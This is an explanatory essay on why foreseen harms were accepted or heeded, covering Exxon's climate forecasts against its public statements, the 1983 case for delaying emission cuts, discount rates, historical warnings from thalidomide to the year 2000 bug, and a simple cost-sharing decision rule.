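Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off the heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of this radiation on its way out to space and sends part of it back down. The warmer air then holds more water vapour, which also absorbs infrared and adds to the warming.

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 5 or 6°C. The world burned so little coal then that he expected a doubling to take thousands of years, and he looked forward to milder winters. He was right that carbon dioxide would warm the world, but his estimate of the warming was about double the correct figure, and carbon dioxide has risen far faster than he expected.

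In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned him that by 2000 the air would contain about 25 per cent more carbon dioxide, enough to change the climate markedly. The actual rise was about 15 per cent. The advisers did not suggest burning less fuel, and the only remedy they discussed was scattering reflective particles over the sea.

The White House later asked for an independent check on the science, and in July 1979 nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), put the most probable warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide near 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The group looked for any overlooked effect that could make the warming negligible and found none. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews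 climate science, now gives the same best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

They were much less sure when carbon dioxide would double. It would happen by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4 per cent a year, but not until well into the twenty-second century if use stayed constant. They also said that waiting for proof was dangerous, because the oceans could absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades. People might get no warning "until the CO2 loading is such that an appreciable climate change is inevitable".

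### Exxon's forecasts

In July 1977 the Exxon scientist James Black briefed the company's Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in the past 150,000 years. In 1982 a confidential briefing with a new temperature forecast circulated widely among Exxon's managers.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked forecasts like these against later temperatures. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists, and found 16 forecasts in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners. The other four came from outside research.

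For each forecast, Supran and colleagues compared the predicted and measured warming per decade from the year of publication to 2019, or to the forecast's last year if that came sooner. They counted a forecast as accurate if the stated uncertainties could account for the difference between the two rates. Ten of the 16 forecasts met this standard.

A forecast can pass this test by luck if it has too much carbon dioxide in the air but too little warming from each tonne. Supran and colleagues therefore also compared the warming with the extra heating that caused it. When carbon dioxide rises from a concentration *C*₀ to *C*, the extra heating in watts per square metre is about

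5.35 × ln(*C*/*C*₀)

which gives 3.7 for a doubling. Twelve of the 16 forecasts passed this second test. The published range of "63 to 83%" runs from 10 out of 16 up to 10 out of 12, the score on the first test when all the scenarios in one graph count as a single forecast.

On average the forecasts predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, close to the warming that occurred. Eighteen academic and government forecasts from 1970 to 2007 averaged 0.19°C. Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, on which 100 per cent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that the temperature will not change. The company's own models averaged 72 per cent on warming over time, compared with 69 per cent for the academic and government models.

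The pass rate is a rough measure, because a forecast with wide error bars passes more easily than a precise one. The 1982 forecast narrowly failed despite a skill score of 82 per cent. The 16 forecasts are far from independent, since seven came from one modelling project in 1985, and three date from after 2000, when the warming was already plain. The earliest, from 1977, predicted far too much warming and scored only 22 per cent. Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert help in some of the lawsuits against oil companies, but the documents are public and anyone can repeat the calculation. Despite these limitations, the forecasts of the early 1980s were good enough to base decisions on.

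### What Exxon told the public

A 1988 internal memo set out the company's public position, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil, and its executives were still taking this line in the 2010s. Supran and colleagues set the public statements beside the internal work:

| Subject | Company scientists | Public statements |
|---|---|---|
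| Climate models | Forecasts about as accurate as those of academics | "completely unproven" (Lee Raymond, chief executive, 1999); "not competent" (Rex Tillerson, his successor, 2013) |
| 600 rather than 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide | 1.3°C more warming (1982) | "We do not really know" (Tillerson, 2015) |
| When people could detect man-made warming | About 2000, give or take five years (reports from 1979 to 1985) | Too uncertain to measure the human role (2004) |
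| A coming ice age | Warming would overwhelm any natural cooling (1977) | "prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s (Raymond, 1997) |

The company's spokesman, Todd Spitler, replied that people who say "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". According to CBS News' *Exxon Mobil accurately predicted warming since 1970s, study finds* (2023), he said the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that critics had misrepresented "well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. Michigan Public (2023) noted that the company had not addressed the paper's specifics.

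Spitler was right that Exxon's scientists were keeping pace with everyone else. They published much of their work, and Supran and colleagues conclude that the company knew as much as academic and government scientists. Unlike DuPont, Exxon was not hiding a danger that only it had discovered. But its public statements gave a false account of the science, which a debate about policy does not explain. They are all the harder to defend because Raymond was dismissing as speculation the kind of work his own scientists did well.

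It is hard to tell how much the campaign delayed action. Exxon's silence cannot explain why the government did little in the early 1980s, since officials had the Charney report. The campaign probably mattered more in the 1990s, when the United States was deciding whether to accept binding limits, but there were other obstacles then too. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

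### The 1983 case for waiting

In 1980 Congress voted to subsidise synthetic oil made from coal, and in the same law it requested a study of carbon dioxide's effects, which the National Research Council published as *Changing Climate* (1983). The committee, led by the physicist William Nierenberg, advised the country to study the climate, prepare to adapt and develop alternative fuels, but not to cut fossil fuel use yet. Its members did not doubt that the climate would warm, and wrote that they were "deeply concerned" and that "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined."

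In *Future Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Fossil Fuels*, one of the report's chapters, Nordhaus and Yohe (1983) gave low, medium and high values to ten uncertain quantities, such as population growth and the cost of extracting coal. They ran a sample of 1,000 of the 59,049 possible combinations through a model of the world economy. They found even odds that carbon dioxide would reach double its pre-industrial level between 2050 and 2100, a one-in-four chance that it would do so before 2050, and a one-in-twenty chance before 2035. They expected emissions to grow by about 1.6 per cent a year until 2025. Emissions have roughly doubled since 1983, which is close to that rate.

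The harm also looked manageable. Roger Revelle, who had led the 1965 advisers' work on carbon dioxide, expected the sea to rise about 70 centimetres in a century and thought the West Antarctic ice sheet would take at least 200 years to collapse. Another member saw little danger to American farming over the next few decades, except on irrigated farms.

Early cuts looked expensive and ineffective. The EPA published its own report the same week, forecasting a much more alarming 5°C of warming by 2100. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010) point out in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* that its advice was nevertheless similar. The EPA's analysts calculated that banning coal and shale oil from 2000 would still leave 3.5°C, and considered a ban economically and politically impossible. Fossil fuels also did a great deal of good. Over the next few decades, coal supplied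 most of the electricity that helped hundreds of millions of people in China out of poverty.

Finally, the committee expected to know more soon. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote its policy chapter, had led an earlier panel that made the same argument: "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

### Discounting over a century

The case for waiting is much stronger if harm in the distant future counts for less than harm today. Nordhaus spelled this out in his later work. Suppose that spending $50 billion on cutting emissions now would prevent $1 trillion of damage in a hundred years. Economists often build the discount rate *r* from three numbers:

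*r* = *δ* + *η* × *g*

Here *δ* is the yearly discount applied only because something happens later, *g* is the yearly growth of income per person, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar comes to matter less as people get richer. At 2 per cent growth, people will be about seven times as rich in a century, so losing a dollar will hurt them less. Spending money now on their behalf therefore in effect transfers it from poorer people to richer ones.

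Nordhaus's later models used values close to *δ* = 1.5 per cent, *η* = 2 and *g* = 2 per cent, which give a discount rate of 5.5 per cent. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern used *δ* = 0.1 per cent, *η* = 1 and *g* = 1.3 per cent, which give a rate of 1.4 per cent.

| Discount rate | Value today of preventing the damage | Worth $50 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $249 billion | Yes |
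| 2% | $138 billion | Yes |
| 3% | $52 billion | Barely |
| 5.5% | $4.7 billion | No |

The same damage counts for about fifty times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's. The choice of rate is partly ethical. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, whose work the formula comes from, wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments merely because they come later was "ethically indefensible". Stern largely agreed, and kept 0.1 per cent only to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive to enjoy the benefit. Nordhaus replied that the rate should match what people earn on other investments. If $50 billion would grow to more than $1 trillion elsewhere, it would be better to invest it and compensate the victims. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has set up a fund to do this.

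### How the argument has fared

The 1983 report had few critics at first. Of more than twenty reviewers of the draft, two objected to its balance. One thought it should have done more to calm people's fears. The other, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that it gave an impression of "let's cool it" and wanted the committee to promote nuclear power.

In 2008 Oreskes and two other historians, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell, argued that William Nierenberg, the committee's chairman, had overridden its scientists in favour of its economists. Nierenberg's son and his colleagues went through the minutes and letters and found no sign that any member dissented from the conclusions. Congress had asked for a study of the economic effects, and neither the Charney report nor other major reviews of the time had called for emissions cuts. On this evidence the committee's advice was typical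 of its time, though it may still have been wrong.

The advice to wait and learn depended on the government paying for the research, but federal spending on renewable energy research fell by more than three-quarters during the 1980s. The public health experts who cleared leaded petrol in 1926 had also made further research a condition, and that condition was not met either.

The second was that learning more did not lead to cuts in emissions. Scientists learned quickly, and in 1995 the IPCC reported that it could detect a human influence on the climate. Power stations last for decades and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so each year of waiting committed the world to more warming. More than half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels has entered the air since 1990.

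Economists have moved towards favouring earlier action. Moritz Drupp and three colleagues surveyed about 200 experts on discounting in 2018, and the median answer for the long-term rate was 2 per cent. At that rate, the $50 billion in the example is easily worth spending. Martin Weitzman of Harvard argued that a small chance of catastrophe could matter more than the best guess, so cutting emissions is partly insurance. Nordhaus had long favoured a carbon tax that starts low and rises. The recommended starting price in the 2023 version of his model is more than ten times as high as in the first version, after adjusting for inflation.

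The committee was right that people would be richer on average, as world income per person has nearly doubled since 1983. But many of the people whom warming hurts most are poor farmers in hot countries, and they have done least to cause it. In their case, the objection to taxing the poor to help the rich becomes a reason to cut emissions, because richer people would be paying to help poorer ones.

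One of the committee's less noticed suggestions was that other greenhouse gases might be easier to control than carbon dioxide. This worked well for CFCs, which governments began to restrict four years later, though they did so to protect the ozone layer.

### What governments did and what cheap solar power changed

Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, but set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, and all share the aim of keeping warming well below 2°C. The United States left that agreement for the second time in January 2026. CFCs had been an easier problem because they had few producers and affordable substitutes, whereas fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy.

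Fossil fuels released about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Carbon dioxide now makes up about 425 parts per million of the air, compared with 334 when Charney's group met and about 280 before the industrial revolution. In 2024 the world was about 1.5°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century.

Nordhaus and Yohe found that the largest source of uncertainty about carbon dioxide in 2100 was how easily other energy sources could replace fossil fuels. This mattered more than economic growth and over three times as much as population. They wrote that nobody had pointed this out before. Later experts' forecasts of these energy sources were much less accurate than the climate scientists' forecasts. In 2009, for example, the International Energy Agency expected the world to have 244 gigawatts of solar power in 2030, but the world passed that figure by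 2016.

The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. World solar capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt in 2000 to more than 2,000 in 2024. That is eleven doublings, which at that rate would cut the price by 91 per cent, and the actual fall was larger. The price of lithium-ion batteries, which can store solar power for the evening and run cars, fell from well over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about $108 in 2025.

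Climate forecasts helped make solar power cheap. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, partly because of concern about the climate, and this gave manufacturers, later mostly in China, a reason to build large factories. The forecasts had led a few governments to pay for solar power while it was expensive, and once it was cheap, people bought it whether or not they cared about the climate. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels, equal to more than a third of the capacity of its power stations, mainly because grid electricity was expensive and unreliable. More than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide that year were electric.

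So far this has slowed the growth of emissions but not reversed it, and the world burned a record amount of coal in 2025. Late that year the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, compared with the 3–3.5°C projected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

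## Warnings that were heeded and warnings that were wrong

The warnings about leaded petrol and PFOA are famous because they were right and the people in charge carried on anyway. A list of such cases leaves out the correct warnings that people acted on and the warnings that were wrong, so it can't show how often people ignore correct warnings or how often warnings are correct. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by remembering an unrepresentative sample of cases.

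The European Environment Agency's first collection of case studies, published in 2001, includes no examples of needless precautions. Its editors asked industry representatives for some but received none that they thought suitable.

A fair sample would need cases of all four kinds:

| | Heeded | Not heeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Poisonous aircraft varnish in Britain | Leaded petrol, PFOA |
| **Wrong or overstated** | Swine flu in the United States, 1976 | Coffee as a cause of pancreatic cancer |

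Invented numbers show how much the missing cases matter. Suppose that a historian in each of two imaginary countries finds 50 correct warnings that officials ignored:

| Warnings (invented numbers) | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and heeded | 150 | 10 |
| Right and ignored | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong and heeded | 80 | 5 |
| Wrong and ignored | 720 | 35 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

The two historians could write the same book, even though only 20 per cent of the warnings in Country A were correct, compared with 60 per cent in Country B. Country A's officials were good at telling correct warnings from wrong ones, since they heeded 75 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Country B's officials ignored five-sixths of the correct warnings and hardly did better than chance at telling the two kinds apart.

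### Aircraft varnish in wartime Britain

At the 1925 conference on leaded petrol, Alice Hamilton cited wartime Britain as a model for dealing with an industrial poison. British factories had painted the fabric wings of warplanes with dope, a varnish containing tetrachlorethane. This solvent was cheap and tightened the fabric, but its fumes damaged workers' livers. According to the US Public Health Service's record, Hamilton said about 92 workers had fallen ill and 12 had died. She said every death had led to a question in Parliament, and that the government had announced a substitute in 1917.

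The government's actual response was less impressive, although it finished a year earlier than she said. By 1914, a German commission had already recommended banning these varnishes, after 12 of 15 workers who regularly used them fell ill and two died, according to a review of the chemical by the CDC, the American public health agency. When British workers fell ill late that year, government doctors blamed the fumes, and officials chose to improve ventilation and keep the varnish. In February 1915 a minister told Parliament that the authorities were "thoroughly satisfied" with the precautions (Hansard, 1915). By the end of the month, a second young woman from the same factory had died. The minister replied that the fumes must have poisoned her before the new ventilation was working (Hansard, 1915).

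That October the War Office decided to make a varnish containing tetrachlorethane compulsory in new Army contracts, a minister later admitted (Hansard, 1916). He defended the choice by saying that the varnish contained less of the poison than two of the main commercial brands. In March 1916 another minister explained that the safer varnish needed an ingredient nobody in Britain made commercially (Hansard, 1916). Two more women died in May. By August there was enough of the safer varnish, and the government told contractors to stop using tetrachlorethane unless they could not get a substitute (Hansard, 1916). In 1918 a minister confirmed that aircraft varnish no longer caused jaundice.

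The CDC review gives 70 cases rather than 92, but also gives 12 deaths. Neither case count is reliable, because doctors did not have to report the disease until 1916. Britain took more than a year and a half to remove the poison, and acted only after people had died. But it acted during a war, when aircraft were in very short supply.

### Thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. A month later the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that Germans had been buying since 1957. The drug would go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey and her colleagues thought that the safety studies were poor and that some of the clinical reports read like testimonials. She repeatedly asked for more data, which restarted the 60-day period each time, while the company complained to her superiors.

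In February 1961 Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration, read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numb and tingling hands and feet after taking it for months. She did not yet suspect that the drug caused birth defects. She asked Merrell, the company seeking approval to sell it, about the nerve damage, and then whether a drug that could harm an adult's nerves was safe for a fetus. In May she told the company that it had to prove the drug was safe. Merrell had no good evidence either way. In November the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and its German maker withdrew it.

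Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA found 17 in the United States, and some of their mothers had taken samples that Merrell had given to more than a thousand doctors for a supposed trial. Kelsey knew of an unexplained side effect and had a sensible question about pregnancy, and the law let her wait for the answer. She did not foresee the harm in the sense of identifying roughly the right cause and size.

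Her refusal is famous because other countries sold the drug. If every country had refused it, nobody would have known what they had avoided. The victims of excessive caution are also hard to identify, because nobody can tell which patients an undeveloped drug would have saved. Congress tightened the rules for new drugs in 1962, and the number reaching the American market fell by more than half. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman, who later criticised car safety standards, argued that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding bad ones. Other economists disputed how much of the fall was due to the law.

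### Gene splicing and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that genes for cancer or drug resistance would cross into new species and escape from the laboratory, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded limits. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and often bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

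These scientists acted before anyone had been hurt, but the harm they feared has never appeared. In the late 1970s, American researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. The government began relaxing its rules in 1979, and millions of later experiments have caused no known outbreak. If the strict limits had been preventing disasters, relaxing them should have led to some. The fears about ordinary experiments were therefore overstated, though nobody had the evidence to say so in 1975.

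The limits delayed some research and drew politicians into the dispute. When a television interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted raising the alarm, he replied that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", according to Distillations. He added that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over again.

### Three false alarms

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of influenza that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. One of them died. Experts believed that a new strain usually appeared at the end of one winter and returned as an epidemic the next. In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, but officials thought distributing it would then take too long.

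The epidemic never came. By mid-December about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The syndrome was several times as common among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme. Governments spent about $124 million on it, and more than 4,100 lawsuits cost roughly another $100 million, according to the European Environment Agency's later collection.

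There was a reasonable case for the decision. The influenza pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its eventual cost of $224 million as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 11 per cent. Some experts privately put the chance between 2 and 20 per cent. A warning can be worth heeding even if it is probably wrong. The better criticism is that officials never properly discussed storing the vaccine, which would have kept most of the protection and avoided nearly all the injuries.

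In 1977 Canadian researchers found that large doses of saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats. The FDA proposed a ban, but Congress required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the cancers arose through a process that does not occur in people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Saccharin makers lost some sales, and other companies gained a reason to develop new sweeteners.

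Fear of overpopulation probably did far more harm than either of these. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed several million people in that decade, but new crop varieties and fertiliser let food production grow faster than the population. Many governments and aid agencies shared Ehrlich's fear. In 1976–77 India sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure from officials who had quotas to meet. Ehrlich's book was only one influence on that policy.

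### How many alarms are false?

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reviewed 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, after later research had settled many of them. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true. Another researcher had chosen the cases because they were controversial, so warnings that caused no controversy are missing.

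Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, writing for the European Environment Agency, found far fewer false alarms. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation. To count as a genuine false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators had to have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. Their list divides up like this:

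| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence unsettled | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| No regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, saccharin, the slow approval of irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned as badly as in 1970. The 28 real risks include the destruction of the ozone layer and global warming, both of which critics had listed as false alarms in the 1990s. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers.

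They showed that critics often dismiss warnings as false alarms too soon, but their larger conclusion does not follow from this. They examined claims of false alarms and did not count how many regulations were needless or how many dangers regulators missed. Their standard of proof also makes it hard to show that a product is harmless. They note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic". If half of the 32 unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, there could be 20 false alarms instead of four.

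*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007), a reply to an earlier version of the study, objected that its methods could label even nonexistent risks as "real". For example, Cox said the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. The later version still lists monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider this flavouring safe in normal amounts.

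The definition also excludes some of the most harmful scares. A 1998 paper about 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Parents in Britain refused the vaccine, and measles later returned, but the case does not count because regulators kept recommending the vaccine. The definition leaves out the American retreat from nuclear power too, partly because no law banned new plants and partly because cost and radioactive waste were separate concerns. These exclusions are defensible in a study of regulation, but they make false alarms look less harmful than they are.

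### A search for early action

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked in 2020 for people who had dealt with a danger long before it arrived. He wanted cases that resembled the effort to make advanced AI safe. He scored about 20 of them out of 10 on each of seven criteria and took a weighted average:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Years between the action and the danger | 20 |
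| Little feedback on whether the solution was working | 10 |
| Need for a complex prediction | 5 |
| Novelty of the danger | 3 |
| Severity | 2 |
| Little concern among other scientists | 2 |
| Solution useful only against this danger | 2 |

Korzekwa's benchmark was the physicist Leó Szilárd, who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, foresaw that it could make a bomb and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. Szilárd scored 7.24. Antibiotic resistance came next with 7.11, largely because of Fleming's warning, while Asilomar scored 5.70. Korzekwa found no new case that was clearly prescient, though he thought six deserved a closer look. The people in his cases had usually either acted only a few years ahead or been able to learn from their mistakes.

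He spent about 30 minutes on each case and acknowledged how little that could establish. His high estimates were on average 80 per cent above his low ones, and for more than half the cases the high estimate was above Szilárd's score, so many of them could turn out to be better examples than that benchmark. He got the date of the first penicillin-resistant bacteria wrong in the highest-scoring case, which is the kind of error a quick review can miss. The scores also depend heavily on the weights, since lead time alone makes up almost half of the total.

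He found the cases by searching the internet, asking colleagues and offering a reward for suggestions, methods that favour events people remember. An engineer who quietly strengthened a dam thirty years before a flood would probably not appear on the list.

### The year 2000 problem

Successful prevention is easy to forget because the harm never occurs, which is also what happens when a warning is wrong. The year 2000 computer problem is the best-known example. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. A bank's system might then calculate a century of interest, or a hospital's might get every patient's age wrong. The American programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations started work only in the second half of the 1990s. Estimates of the worldwide cost of that work are usually around $300 billion.

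Few computer systems failed on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the warnings about the Y2K bug had been a hoax. Programmers answered that there were few failures because they had fixed the bug in time. The lack of disasters fits both explanations.

Some countries, such as Italy and Russia, spent much less than the United States and Britain on fixing the Y2K bug and had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued from such comparisons that much of the work was unnecessary, and that many organisations could have repaired whatever broke. The comparisons are good evidence against the predictions of general collapse, but weaker evidence that all the spending was wasted, because countries that started late used fewer computers and could install corrections that software companies had already written for customers elsewhere. The problem scored a middling 5.76 in Korzekwa's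 survey, and he noted that it was easy to fix even at fairly short notice.

Some faults that programmers missed show that the danger was real. In Sheffield, a computer that screened pregnant women for the risk of Down's syndrome miscalculated their ages from January 2000, and nobody noticed until May. More than 150 women received the wrong result, and four who had been told their risk was low gave birth to babies with the condition.

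## What decided whether a foreseen harm was accepted

Companies and governments spent heavily on the year 2000 problem, although nobody could say how much harm it would do. DuPont knew that PFOA was in its neighbours' water but would not buy a fairly cheap incinerator for the chemical. The quality of the warnings does not explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that a bank with faulty software would have harmed mainly itself and its customers, while PFOA harmed mainly DuPont's neighbours.

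### A rule for going ahead

A person or company that considers only its own gains and losses will go ahead when

*B* > *p* × *H* × *s* × *d*

where

- *B* is what the decider gains by going ahead, compared with the next best option;
- *p* is the probability that the harm will happen;
- *H* is the size of the harm to everyone, in money;
- *s* is the share of that harm the decider will bear, for example through fines, lawsuits or lost sales;
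- *d* is the discount for delay, which is 1 for immediate harm and falls towards zero the later the harm comes.

Suppose a company can earn £20 million more from a new solvent than from its next best product. The solvent may poison people, and if it does, the damage will total £1 billion twenty years from now. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the discount factor *d* is about 0.38.

| Share the company bears | Expected cost if *p* is 10% | Expected cost if *p* is 90% | Choice |
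|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £0.75 million | £6.8 million | Sells either way |
| 50% | £18.8 million | £170 million | Sells at 10%, stops at 90% |

A company that expects to pay 2 per cent of the damage will sell the solvent even if it is certain to poison people, because the company would then pay only £7.5 million. If scientists raised their estimate of the risk of poisoning from 10 to 90 per cent, it would still sell. If it expected to pay half the damage, the same research would lead it not to sell. In this example, a company that expects to pay less than about 5 per cent of the damage will sell whatever the forecast.

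The inequality that Shapira and Zingales applied to DuPont is a version of this rule, in which the chance and size of punishment determine the share. In *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, Le Menestrel and Rode reviewed many of the European Environment Agency's case studies and similarly concluded that companies usually take a health risk into account only when it is also a risk to the business.

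Bankruptcy also limits how much of the harm a company pays for, since it cannot pay out more than it owns. The American asbestos maker Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with the claims against it.

The rule can describe officials too, if *B* includes votes, budgets and good relations with an industry. Le Menestrel and Rode describe several agencies with conflicting duties. Britain's agriculture ministry had to promote farming while protecting the public from mad cow disease, and the US Department of Energy had to produce nuclear weapons cheaply while protecting workers from the toxic metal beryllium.

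Few people make this calculation explicitly, and it leaves out conscience. Someone who cares about strangers acts as though *s* were larger.

### What a better forecast is worth

In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, showed how to calculate the value of information. Information is valuable to someone making a decision only if at least one possible answer would change what they do.

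Suppose the solvent company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of harm and can pay for a study that will settle the question. If it expects to bear half the damage, selling without the study is worth £1.2 million on average (the £20 million gain minus the £18.8 million expected cost). With the study, it sells nine times out of ten and otherwise drops the solvent, which is worth £18 million on average. It should therefore be willing to pay up to £16.8 million for the study. A company that expects to bear 2 per cent of the damage will sell whatever the result, so the study is worth nothing to it.

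The victims and the company taken together would value the study at £18 million. Without it, the safer choice is not to sell, because the expected damage of £37.7 million is greater than the company's gain. The study would let the company sell in the nine cases out of ten in which the solvent is harmless. (This ignores any benefit to customers.)

A company can have a good reason not to study the harm its product does, because the study may one day reach a court and increase the share of the harm that the company has to pay for. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot leave a rational decision-maker worse off on average, but his proof doesn't allow for other people using the information. Shapira and Zingales argue that the American law on chemicals already in use encouraged manufacturers to hide what they knew and avoid further tests, because it relied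 on them to report the dangers of their own profitable products.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the six accepted harms, then four warnings that people heeded. The delay is the approximate number of years from a clear warning to the main restriction or repair. For American animal feed, it starts with the FDA's 1977 proposal.

| Case | Who gained | Who was harmed | Delay | Substitute at hand | Who had to prove their case | Who could refuse | What finally changed |
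|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | Makers, motorists | Workers, children, the public | 51 | Alcohol blends, cost disputed | Critics | States, cities | Catalytic converters, medical evidence |
| CFCs | Makers, users | Everyone, mostly later | 13 | Cheap for sprays, costly for other uses | Critics | National governments | Threat of US rules, new products to sell |
| Antibiotics in feed | Farmers, drug makers | Patients | 18 (Britain), 40 (US) | Better hygiene | Critics | Parliament, FDA | Evidence of spread, babies' deaths |
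| Cars (US) | Drivers, makers | Drivers, passengers, pedestrians | 43 | Safer designs | Critics | Voters, legislatures | Crash research, Nader's book |
| PFOA | DuPont | Neighbours, workers | 29 | Incinerator | Critics | DuPont, EPA | Lawsuits |
| Carbon dioxide | Most fuel users | Later generations, poor farmers | 60 so far | Limited until solar became cheap | Critics | No single body | Cheap solar power, in part |
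| Aircraft varnish (Britain) | Army, aircraft makers | Factory workers | Under 2 | Scarce until 1916 | Critics | War Office | Supply of safer varnish |
| Thalidomide (US) | Merrell | Unborn children | None | Other sedatives | Maker | FDA | Maker gave up |
| Gene splicing | Researchers | Nobody so far | About 1 | Secure laboratories | Researchers | Researchers, funders | Scientists' own pause |
| Year 2000 problem | Computer owners | The same owners, their customers | About 25 | Four-digit years | Nobody in particular | Each owner | The deadline |

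Ten hand-picked cases cannot show how much a factor usually matters, although a single counterexample can refute the claim that it always decides whether a foreseen harm is accepted. The cases are also not independent, since DuPont, General Motors or Exxon (formerly Standard Oil of New Jersey) had a part in five of the six accepted harms.

### Substitutes

In several cases, people stopped accepting a harm when a cheap substitute was available. American companies gave up CFC spray cans quickly because other propellants cost less, and the British government removed the poisonous varnish once factories could make enough of a safer one.

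PFOA is the clearest exception, because DuPont could have cut its emissions without giving up Teflon. Growth promoters are another, because American farmers kept using them for decades even though farmers who gave them up generally lost little.

Leaded petrol is a less certain exception than critics of the industry suggest. Needleman and Gee call the alcohol additive "equally effective", but figures in the chemist Jones's *Tradeoffs on the Road to More Sustainable* (2023) imply that refiners needed about a hundred times as much alcohol as lead.

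Whether a harm was accepted also depended on who could profit from the substitute. General Motors and its partners controlled tetraethyl lead, whereas anyone could distil alcohol, the alternative. DuPont supported limits on CFCs when it expected to sell the replacements at several times the price. A manufacturer may therefore support a substitute even when it costs customers more.

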